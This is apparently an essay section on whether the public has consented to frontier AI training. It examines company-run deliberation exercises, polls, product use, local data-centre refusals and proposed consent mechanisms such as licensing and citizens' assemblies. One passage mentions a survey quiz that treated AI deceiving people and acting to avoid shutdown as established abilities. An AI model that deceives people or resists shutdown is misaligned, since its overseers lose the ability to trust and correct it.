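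Anthropic's experiment is the most thoroughly documented of these. The company trains its Claude models partly with a written list of principles called a constitution. An AI judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the preferred answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced Anthropic's principles with principles from the public.

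Participants wrote 1,127 statements on Polis, an online platform, and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers supplied 21 statements to get people started, seven of which were based on ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They removed duplicates, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did, and a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to qualify. For example, if 95% of a group containing two-thirds of the participants agreed with a statement, but only 30% of the other group did, about 73% of all participants would agree with it. The statement would still fail, because its score would be 0.29.

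*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is a little unfair in describing the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", because every statement that qualified had the support of at least 72% of both groups. But the scoring protects only groups large enough for the software to detect, so people with a rare disability could still lose every vote. The cut-off for qualifying was also fairly arbitrary, because the researchers set it so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

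The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two documents shared roughly half their concepts, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well in language and mathematics. These results countered the worry that public input would make a model worse. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model followed the public's principles.

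In its first exercise, OpenAI asked outsiders to invent the procedure. It gave ten teams $100,000 each, according to Moats and Ganguly's *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*. Konya's team was one of them, and another built rules from particular cases, such as a guest who refuses to leave someone's flat, because people often agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires.

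In a later study of its own, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI showed people prompts it had selected and four possible answers to each. The participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. An OpenAI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

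Meta's first forum was the largest of the deliberations. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* explains that Meta ran the project with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, and that participants discussed bullying online in small groups. The two later forums covered generative AI, including how open a chatbot should be with users and how long companies should keep people's data.

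Anthropic's interviews involved the most people but no deliberation. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude that asked set questions and followed up on the answers. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common hope was to do better work (19%) and the most common worry was unreliable answers (27%). Anthropic says the results inform how it builds Claude and that it planned a further study of Claude's effects on users' wellbeing.

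The roughly 80,000 people Anthropic interviewed were users who chose to take part, so the figures may be far from the views of the public. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but interviewing more volunteers would not correct the bias from self-selection.

### Asking about behaviour rather than training

All but one of these exercises were about how a model or service should behave, or how to find that out. None addressed the separate question of whether a company should train a particular system.

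The format of Anthropic's 2023 experiment gave participants no way to refuse training. The researchers rewrote every successful statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". A request for the most honest or most friendly response fits that form, but "do not train this model" does not. The researchers would probably have removed a refusal, as they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not make the model do it.

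Konya's trials had a similar limit. A participant who thought AI should not give medical advice at all could say so, but the result would still be guidelines for an AI that already existed. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 study ranked four answers, and they could not use a ranking to say that OpenAI should build nothing more powerful.

The 2025 interviews are a partial exception. Claude asked people an open-ended question about whether AI could develop in ways contrary to what they valued. About 15% raised poor regulation or oversight, and 7% raised loss of control over AI, extinction or similar dangers. These answers show that some users were thinking about more than how chatbots should behave. But Anthropic did not ask whether people wanted the next model, and a person who fears extinction may still want it.

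It is reasonable to ask people how a chatbot should behave, because a company can act on the answer quickly and people can judge a chatbot's reply without understanding how engineers train it. A thousand Americans would also have no right to authorise a risk to everyone else, and the exercises mostly did not claim to be seeking permission. But it would be a mistake to cite them later as evidence that the public had agreed to the technology. People can accept one step and still reject the technology it serves, as most of Pidgeon's participants did when they accepted a balloon test but rejected the geoengineering it was meant to help develop.

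Public deliberation can address the larger question of how fast frontier AI should advance. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, make that decision.

### How much power the companies gave away

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale of six Democracy Levels for judging public deliberation experiments. The levels measure how much of a decision an authority, such as a company or regulator, has handed to a democratic process.

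| Level | Who decides | In the block of flats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority alone | The manager chooses a treatment |
| 1 | The authority, after hearing the public | He sends out a questionnaire, then chooses |
| 2 | The public, unless the authority amends or vetoes the decision by a procedure or criteria set in advance | The owners' vote stands unless it breaks a safety rule they already knew about |
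| 3 | The public, with no veto | The vote binds the manager |
| 4 | The public, whenever a set condition occurs | Any new chemical triggers a binding vote |
| 5 | The public, which also controls the procedure | The owners decide when and how to hold votes |

Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums at Level 1. OpenAI's 2025 study belongs there too, because its staff decided which proposals to accept. The Democratic Inputs trials were at Level 1 at most, since OpenAI had said the results would not bind it. The interviews may not reach even that level, because the framework requires a democratic process to make a collective decision in which participants count as equals, and the 80,508 conversations were held separately, without a collective decision.

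The same exercise could have been at Level 2 if Anthropic had fixed beforehand its grounds for editing or rejecting the public's principles. A binding promise to use those principles would have made it Level 3. None of the exercises moved any company above Level 0 for the decision to start a training run.

Giving a process more power does not always improve it, because a binding vote commits everyone to a poor decision if the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess a process's quality separately from its power, including whether people have time to deliberate and whether outsiders can check what happened. Meta's Oversight Board reaches Level 4 for its binding rulings on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

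Anthropic involved the public less when it published a new constitution in January 2026. Two employees, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, were the lead authors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also credits other staff, "several Claude models" and external reviewers. Willison (2026) noticed that the acknowledgements name fifteen outsiders, including a Catholic priest and a bishop. The reviewers may well have improved the document, but nobody chose them to represent anyone. Landemore objects that Anthropic did not consult the tens of millions of people who use Claude, even though it had already shown that it could consult the public.

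The new document is much harder to write by vote than the old one because it explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways, while people on Polis vote on one sentence at a time. Even so, Anthropic could have shown a draft to a randomly chosen panel and published the panel's objections, at very little cost compared with training a model.

### Who was missing

Moats and Ganguly accept that the teams in OpenAI's programme meant well and tried some ingenious methods. But they object that OpenAI's call for proposals favoured large online exercises that extract general principles from a representative sample. A small group with an unusual problem has little influence in such a sample, and perhaps nobody will think to ask about the problem.

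The researchers tried the opposite approach with a few teachers in Kolkata. They expected the teachers to object that ChatGPT's quiz questions were too Western, and pointed to a sentence about a fox. This didn't bother the teachers, but they worried that if teachers across India used the same tool, pupils would learn to predict the questions. A vote on statements about cultural bias would not have revealed this concern.

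This is a good argument for letting participants choose what to discuss, but a weaker one against large samples, since a few teachers recruited through personal contacts cannot represent a country. Organisers could hold small open discussions first, then put the concerns participants raise to a larger panel.

Most of these exercises probably included few people who distrust AI. After the Democratic Inputs trials, OpenAI noted that people anxious about AI might have been less willing to take part. Anthropic's 2023 experiment screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without that filter had produced poor data. Anthropic's interviews reached only people who already used Claude. Each choice had a practical reason, but an exercise about consent would need to include the people most likely to refuse.

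### Who controls the result

Marci Harris, who runs the civic technology organisation POPVOX, argued that participation with nothing at stake is just "market research". Many of the teams that Moats and Ganguly spoke to had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in their results, and some suspected it had already decided what to do. The same teams said OpenAI had not tried to steer their work. OpenAI's later changes to its Model Spec are some evidence that it was listening, though it kept control of the prompts and the final decision.

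A sponsor can influence the outcome of a deliberation by choosing the question, writing the briefing and deciding which recommendations to follow, even if participants are free to reach their own conclusions. In Bana, villagers likewise learned about the mosquitoes from the project that wanted to release them. An outside body could fairly easily choose the question and write the briefing. Letting it decide which recommendations to follow is harder, because the company would have to give up some control over its own decisions.

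AI companies run some of these experiments, but few Americans trust them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make these decisions, compared with 43% for independent experts.

Ovadya and colleagues reply that leaving everything to governments has its own problems. Companies know more about their systems and can act faster, AI crosses borders, and some governments are not democratic. They also expect company experiments to produce methods that governments can later adopt. These arguments support companies running such exercises, but they give the public little reason to trust an exercise whose sponsor can ignore the result.

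### When an AI summarises what people think

Anthropic used Claude to conduct 80,508 interviews, sort the answers into categories and pick out representative quotations, because its staff could not easily have read them all. A small team of researchers then analysed the results. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to report what people thought of products like it.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that summarising software tends to lose unusual opinions and make people sound more united than they are. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may group them under a heading such as "community impact" or leave them out, and the participants could not easily tell.

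The software's own values may also affect the result. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with an international survey of values. Some were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. OpenAI found a subtler problem when it compared two ways of turning people's comments into rules. In one conversation, a human researcher realised that participants would want the model to pick up on an indirect hint of suicide, but the automated method missed it.

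Defenders can fairly answer that the alternative is often to ignore most of what people write. Weinberg thinks AI could let tens of thousands of people take part in structured discussions, with translation and plain-language explanations for those who need them. The software could also flag minority opinions, and participants could see how it classified their answers and correct mistakes.

People could also read the interviews. Reading all of Anthropic's interviews at ten minutes each would take about 13,400 hours, or roughly four months for a team of 20, plus translation. Checking a random thousand would take one person about a month. A company that wanted to rely on the results for an important decision could afford both.

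Landemore knows these weaknesses and still wants companies to consult the world through their chatbots, because she thinks there may be no time for anything slower. She concedes that such a consultation would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion rather than discarding the constitutions. She wants slower human deliberation to check and replace the first results. Konya and colleagues argue more modestly that many existing ways of making decisions have far worse limitations.

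Both defences work well against the claim that flawed consultation is useless. The comparison with constitutions is less reassuring about consent, because the women concerned lived under those laws for generations before anyone corrected them. A company that discovers it left people out can rewrite its chatbot's rules next year, but consulting those people later will not let it recall the weights of a dangerous model it has already published.

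Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing a decision is strongest when it affects outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out and the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. One of their examples is how safe an increasingly capable model must be before a company releases it. By the same test, the case is much weaker for decisions about a chatbot's tone, since a user who dislikes it can usually stop using the chatbot.

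## Opinion polls, product use and data-centre disputes as signs of consent to AI

None of the AI companies' own exercises asked the public whether a company should train its next system. Pollsters have come closer, and most Americans tell them that AI is moving too fast. But more than a billion people use AI, which a company might take as permission to continue. Some towns have refused to host the data centres where companies train and run their models.

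### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly".

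Some of these people may have had no real opinion and picked the answer that sounded prudent. But when pollsters offered "not sure" as an answer in February, 16% chose it and 63% still said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want it to stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. The most popular was slowing down, at 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

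In the same poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people can be concerned about a danger without thinking it likely. When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction in April 2023, 46% were at least somewhat worried about AI, compared with 66% about nuclear weapons and 25% about an alien invasion. Earlier in the survey, before YouGov named any cause, only 43% had been concerned about extinction in general. Naming a danger seems to create some of the concern, so the 38% who were very concerned in 2026 are probably better evidence of serious worry than the 73% who were at least somewhat concerned.

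The finding that more Americans are negative than positive about AI does not depend on one pollster. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. He left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, which can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the question to a random sample, the figure was 3%.

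All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, though the size of the gap depended on which answers people could choose. In Pew's survey, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% said they were more excited, and 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac's March survey left less room for mixed feelings. It asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 34% said more good.

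### How wording and sponsors change the answer

YouGov's 2023 survey also tested three ways of asking about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The plain question got 57% support. A version mentioning that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause got 61%, and one that added their critics' arguments got 60%. YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference. But only about 330 people answered each version, so each result has a margin of error of more than five points, and the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

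Asking about two aims separately can hide a conflict between them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% in the same poll thought it important to stay ahead of China. At least 55% therefore wanted both, but their answers don't show which they would give up. A Fox News poll asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten preferred careful development. This result is clearer, although few people would reject an option described as careful.

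Two groups with opposing interests polled American voters in the same week of November 2025, when Congress was considering whether to stop states from passing their own AI laws. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, wanted a single national policy. Demand Progress, the advocacy group that published *National AI Toplines* (2025), was on the other side.

| Sponsor | Position | Share of voters choosing it |
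|---|---|---|
| TechNet | There should be a single national AI policy | 75% |
| TechNet | State and local authorities should not set AI security standards | 68% |
| Demand Progress | States should not be allowed to make their own AI laws | 35% |
| Demand Progress | There should be one national standard, and states should not add to it | 34% |

Each sponsor could truthfully say that most voters agreed with it, and some of these answers are compatible. A voter can want a national policy and also want her state to be able to add to it, and 53% chose that combination when Demand Progress offered it. But the gap between 68% and 35% on keeping states out is too large to explain that way. Demand Progress began its survey by asking whether people trusted technology companies to prioritise safety, which may have made them more likely to favour state laws.

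The same caution applies to the best-known poll on superintelligence, a survey of 2,000 American adults commissioned in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which also organised a statement that year calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% opposed developing "superhuman AI" under current conditions. That includes 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and about 34% who would allow it once developers had shown that it was safe and controllable. Most respondents did not reject the technology outright, but very few were content with how companies were developing it.

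Before answering, people read a description of superhuman AI. It mentioned enormous possible benefits and extreme risks, but it also included the claim, attributed to many researchers, that such AI might follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. The institute then presented the results in a way that suited its case. Its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), put support for the status quo at only 5%, counting just the people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Adding those happy to leave it to normal business processes raises the total to 16%, which is still small.

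The survey also included a quiz on what AI can already do. Among people with high scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. This gap is limited evidence that informed people are more cautious, because the quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who believes those things has more reason to worry. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, an unusually high share.

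### What a poll cannot establish

A quiz about AI's abilities tests only part of what a person would need to know to give informed consent. They would also need some idea of the odds of harm, the benefits and the number of systems still to come. The polls on AI's pace can't test Häggström's guess that most people would refuse to risk an AI disaster for a much longer life, because they cover worry and speed without specifying a risk or a trade-off. The answers are also first reactions, unlike the recommendations of Snohomish County's assembly.

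A poll doesn't give anyone a binding choice. On the Democracy Levels scale, a company that reads a poll and then decides for itself is at Level 1 at best. Voters who want slower development also may not know whom to elect. Labow reports that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

Attitudes to AI also differ outside the United States. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. An American majority for slowing down therefore does not represent world opinion. But a person in another country who feels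 positive about AI has not given an American company permission to put her at risk, and most countries were in neither survey.

Polls are better at refuting a claim of consent than at establishing one. If a company claimed that Americans had agreed to the current pace of AI development, 64% saying it was "too fast" would be strong evidence against the claim. If that figure fell to 30%, it still wouldn't establish consent, because the company wouldn't have asked anyone's permission.

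### Whether using AI counts as consent

A company could reply that people show what they want by what they do. Nobody has to start or keep using a chatbot, yet use has grown quickly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of American adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November 2025. People who keep using chatbots presumably find them useful, and they know far more about the product than someone answering a pollster's first question about it.

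Treating the use of AI products as consent is a version of the implied consent that Wong criticised in the debate over geoengineering. The journalist Sigal Samuel rejected it for AI in *Vox* in 2024. It doesn't meet the ordinary standard of informed consent, because users rarely know what risks the developer is taking with its next model and may have little freedom to refuse. For example, an employer may expect the work in half the time because colleagues use AI.

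Many people who use AI also think it is developing too fast, which conflicts with the consent their use supposedly implies. In late 2025, 38% of adults had never used AI, and the following September 64% thought it was developing too fast. Even if all the non-users were in that 64%, the other 26 points would have to come from users. Users were 62% of adults, so at least two in five of them thought AI was developing too fast. The real share is probably higher, because some non-users have no complaint about the pace and others have since started using AI.

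Using AI does not seem to be a sign of feeling safe about it. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Age may explain part of this, as adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65. Gallup has since found a similar pattern across countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

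A person can rationally use a technology while wishing that its makers would slow down. If she gives up chatbots, she loses all of their benefits but remains exposed to almost all of the danger, because the next training run will go ahead anyway. Similarly, if eight owners in a block of flats vote against treating the water in their shared tank but still drink from it, we can infer that they are thirsty, and perhaps that they think one more glass will not hurt them, but not that they consent to the treatment.

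Accepting a product is also different from accepting its successor. A student who uses a chatbot to practise French has no experience of a system that could run a laboratory or a cyberattack, which may not exist when she signs up. Her subscription does help to pay for that system, and a large enough boycott might slow a company down. But she can at most accept the risk for herself, not for people who never use AI and would face the same danger from a catastrophe. Like Anthropic's interviews with its users, a count of users leaves out those most likely to refuse.

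### When worry and behaviour part

Defenders of the companies have better evidence when they question how seriously to take the worry expressed in polls. People can easily tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most of those who expected extinction were apparently more concerned about other issues.

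People's behaviour can also contradict their stated fears. Americans worry about Chinese technology, yet the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both main American app stores after its release in January 2025, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. A third of American adults also reported using TikTok despite repeated national security warnings.

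These mismatches are a good reason not to treat every worried answer as a firm refusal. Someone who expected AI to kill her children would probably rank it above petrol prices, but she might also leave it off a list of two issues because she can do something about her rent and sees no way to affect a training run. Similarly, downloading DeepSeek suggests that a person thinks her own use is harmless, but she could still want her government to restrict the company. Behaviour is most informative when people have a real chance to stop something and must give something up to do it. Few members of the public have had that chance with AI models, but some have had it with data centres.

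### Local refusals of data centres

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data-centre complex linked to Amazon. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, had wanted the city to annex the desert site, which would have given it access to city water. Residents objected to the project's demand for water and electricity, and to its secrecy, because officials had signed agreements not to name the eventual user. After the vote, Beale switched to air cooling, which needs far less water, and pursued the project outside the city limits with power from the local electricity company.

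The city council in Chandler, Arizona, voted 7 to 0 in December 2025 against rezoning land for another data centre. Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator working on behalf of the AI industry, had urged the city to approve it and warned that the federal government might soon take such decisions away from towns. She argued partly about AI and national policy. Residents talked mostly about noise, water and power, and a council member asked how Chandler would benefit.

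Microsoft gave up a data-centre site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025, before the village board took a final vote. Residents had complained about the effects on electricity, water and rural land. The company cited their feedback and said it would look for another site in the area. This was a considerable success for the village, but as in Key Haven, the refusal ruled out only one site.

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who would oppose an AI data centre in their community rose from 65% in March 2026 to 72% in September. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to a pro-AI political fund, has about $50 million and plans to spend millions defending data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

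Most of the available evidence suggests that people judge data centres more by their local effects than by their views on AI. In the March poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, as Texas Scorecard (2026) reports. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it, a much more favourable result than Quinnipiac's. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if electricity bills would rise by $5 a month, and to 12% if they would rise by $50. People whose main concern was whether humanity should build frontier AI would be unlikely to change their minds over $5 a month.

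Views of AI barely changed between Quinnipiac's two polls. The share expecting it to do more harm than good in daily life went from 55% to 53%, while opposition to local data centres rose by seven points. A general turn against AI is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise. Objections to AI and to data centres can still overlap. A resident who sees little value in AI has less reason to put up with the noise, just as people who disliked 3G saw no need for the masts. She may also fear human extinction but complain about water, because a zoning board will listen to that complaint.

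When a council votes on a data centre, it usually weighs jobs and tax revenue against land, water and power. Approval is therefore not consent to a training run, nor does a refusal necessarily mean that the council rejects AI. The company may use the building to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or store photographs, and it can change the use after the vote.

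## Consent mechanisms for frontier AI training runs

When a town council votes on a data centre, it decides whether to allow the building, but the company still decides what to train there. A consent procedure that also covered the training run would have to avoid four failures that recur in the earlier cases.

| How the attempt failed | Examples |
|---|---|
| Organisers asked too late | Harvard had a launch site and a launch company before it contacted any Saami body; people in Alameda learned of the sea-salt test after spraying had begun |
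| Organisers asked the wrong public | One Haida village voted on iron for a shared ocean; Target Malaria worked hardest in the villages, while its opponents were organising nationally |
| People had no real way to refuse | Make Sunsets asked nobody; participants in OpenAI's study could rank answers but could not reject the next model |
| The people asked had no authority beyond the site | Souroukoudingan's agreement did not bind Burkina Faso's government; Key Haven's refusal ruled out only Key Haven |

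Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. If organisers ask earlier, they have less to describe, and if they ask more people, those who live closest to the danger have less say.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People who live near a mosquito release are exposed to the mosquitoes first, so it makes sense to ask them first. People who live near a data centre put up with its noise and demand for water, but a dangerous model would threaten them no more than anyone else. A training run therefore has no natural host community. The nearest equivalent is the country where the company operates, which has a claim to decide because it can regulate the company, not because its citizens face more risk than other people.

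Most of the earlier projects needed somebody else's cooperation. SPICE depended on public research money, SCoPEx on a state-owned launch company and Target Malaria on permits. An AI company with its own investors and computers needs much less help and can keep more information to itself. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, unusually deep access to its internal information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. Even if the redactions were justified, people can hardly give informed consent based on evidence they are not allowed to see.

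Target Malaria worked in Burkina Faso for seven years before its first release. AI develops much faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that models could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI developers. He also describes political institutions as very slow by comparison. At this pace, a model would be obsolete before the public finished a seven-year consultation on it.

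Governments also see more to lose by coming second in AI than in gene-drive mosquitoes. And more than a billion people already use AI, whereas nobody had to give anything up when Harvard cancelled its geoengineering balloon experiment. But a pause in training need not switch off any existing product, so this last difference matters less than it seems. One proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would have companies temporarily use all their computing power to run the models they already have.

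Consent is easier in one respect for AI training than for gene drives, because engineers can stop a training run at any time, save the weights and resume later, while a released gene drive keeps spreading. The public could therefore decide in stages whether a run should continue, provided that somebody has the authority to order a stop.

### Who could decide, and what they could refuse

| Mechanism | Who decides | What they can refuse | Speed | Who enforces it |
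|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation and licensing | Lawmakers, then an agency | Training, internal use or release, depending on the law | Months or years for the law, weeks for a licence | The state |
| Referendum | Voters | The proposal on the ballot | Months if an election is already due | The state |
| Consent assembly | A national mini-public | Whatever the law puts before it | Weeks or months | The state, if the law makes the result binding |
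| Global citizens' assembly | People from around the world | A faster pace of development | Probably a year or more to set up | Nobody directly |
| Landemore's three-tier consultation | AI users, then online groups, then assemblies | Uses of AI, in general terms | Months for a draft, years for the rest | Reputation and exclusion from shared projects |
| Standing citizens' council | 100 people serving two-year terms | Sets of rules for AI models | Weeks, once members have had their training | Whoever gives the council its powers |
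| Continuing consent | Any of the bodies above | Carrying on | At each renewal | Whoever issued the permission |

Only a government can force a company to stop, so the other mechanisms depend on the law or on the company's goodwill. In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the United States regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine any model above a computing-power threshold, and the government could block an unsafe release, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Senators have been negotiating a bill that would give the government a similar power and impose a duty of care on AI companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

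Regulators who can only block a model's release act too late to control its training or internal use. A licensing law meant to secure consent would have to require permission before training and again before internal use.

Some lawmakers want to refuse consent in advance. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the ban would be permanent. Later lawmakers could repeal it, but a permanent ban sets no conditions under which the public could reconsider.

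Laws made by elected representatives bind people who disagree, and voters can replace the lawmakers. But an election result is weak evidence of what voters want done with AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which both Democrats and Republicans wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. The poll came from a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against, and few people would choose billionaires over the public when asked in those terms. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. A senator who won by campaigning on petrol prices has a right to vote on AI licensing, but cannot claim that voters elected her to approve a training run.

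A referendum would let people vote on AI separately from other issues, such as petrol prices. The United States has no national referendum, although many states let citizens put laws on the ballot. A state could regulate companies within its borders this way, but a developer could train elsewhere, and the Senate draft would override state AI laws, presumably including those passed by voters. A ballot also suits simple questions better than technical ones, because voters can't attach conditions, such as particular tests, to a yes vote. AI companies' products could also influence the result. Campaigners already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters, according to *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (David Altman, 2026).

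### Assemblies, from a county to the world

A consent assembly would be a mini-public with the power to say no. Kyi and colleagues proposed such assemblies for data collection, and a law could set one up for frontier training. Mini-publics can work fairly quickly. For example, New America reports that an assembly of 40 residents in Snohomish County needed only three weekends. They can also work across languages. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that EU institutions have brought together about 2,000 randomly selected citizens in ten panels, and it proposes several citizen juries working in parallel on advanced AI. One jury would review safety, others would consider jobs, rights and shared global interests, and a further jury would settle conflicts between them.

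Splitting the subject would save time, but the hard part is weighing these concerns against each other, and the jury at the top would have to do most of that. Its members would need to hear much of the evidence again. A single assembly that set general limits in advance would probably be more useful than four that examined each model. In an emergency, officials could act within those limits without waiting for forty people to meet, and a later assembly could judge whether they had stayed within them.

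A national assembly can represent one country at most. In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and governments. They base their argument on a game called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, and a hunter leaves only when he stops trusting the others to stay. Landemore and Tang think AI companies and governments are in this position, with a shared slowdown as the stag and a temporary lead as the hare.

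An example with invented numbers shows how much trust a shared slowdown requires. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each developer, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. A developer should slow down if the chance that all its rivals will do so is above 60%. If it has four rivals who each keep their word 85% of the time, independently of one another, that chance is only 52%. At 90% each, it is 66%, so a modest gain in trust can change the decision.

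Landemore and Tang want to create this trust through verification and a witness whom every side believes. If companies choose their own evaluators and set their own thresholds, the evaluations cannot reassure a rival government. A global assembly might be more credible, but about 17 percent of its members would be Chinese citizens, who would go home to a government that punishes dissent. Because the members would be ordinary people, they would also depend on technical inspectors to detect cheating.

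The game may also be different. If a government believes that racing while everybody else slows down is worth 12, it will race even if it trusts its rivals completely. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins", which sounds more like this second game. Such a government would have to be convinced that winning the race could ruin the winner before verification could change its mind.

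Landemore's three-tier plan is meant to produce results within months. In the first tier, AI models would question huge numbers of people and draft a statement of what those people want AI to do and never do. The findings would be broken down by region to keep disagreements visible. In the second, people would deliberate online with help from AI facilitators and revise the draft. The third would add local and national assemblies, referendums where possible, and a final global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, has similar aims.

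The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite against violators. Those who refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable terms for buying chips. That threat could work on a country with few chips of its own, but it is much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones. Developers could learn from the plan what people around the world fear about AI, but it gives nobody the power to refuse a particular training run.

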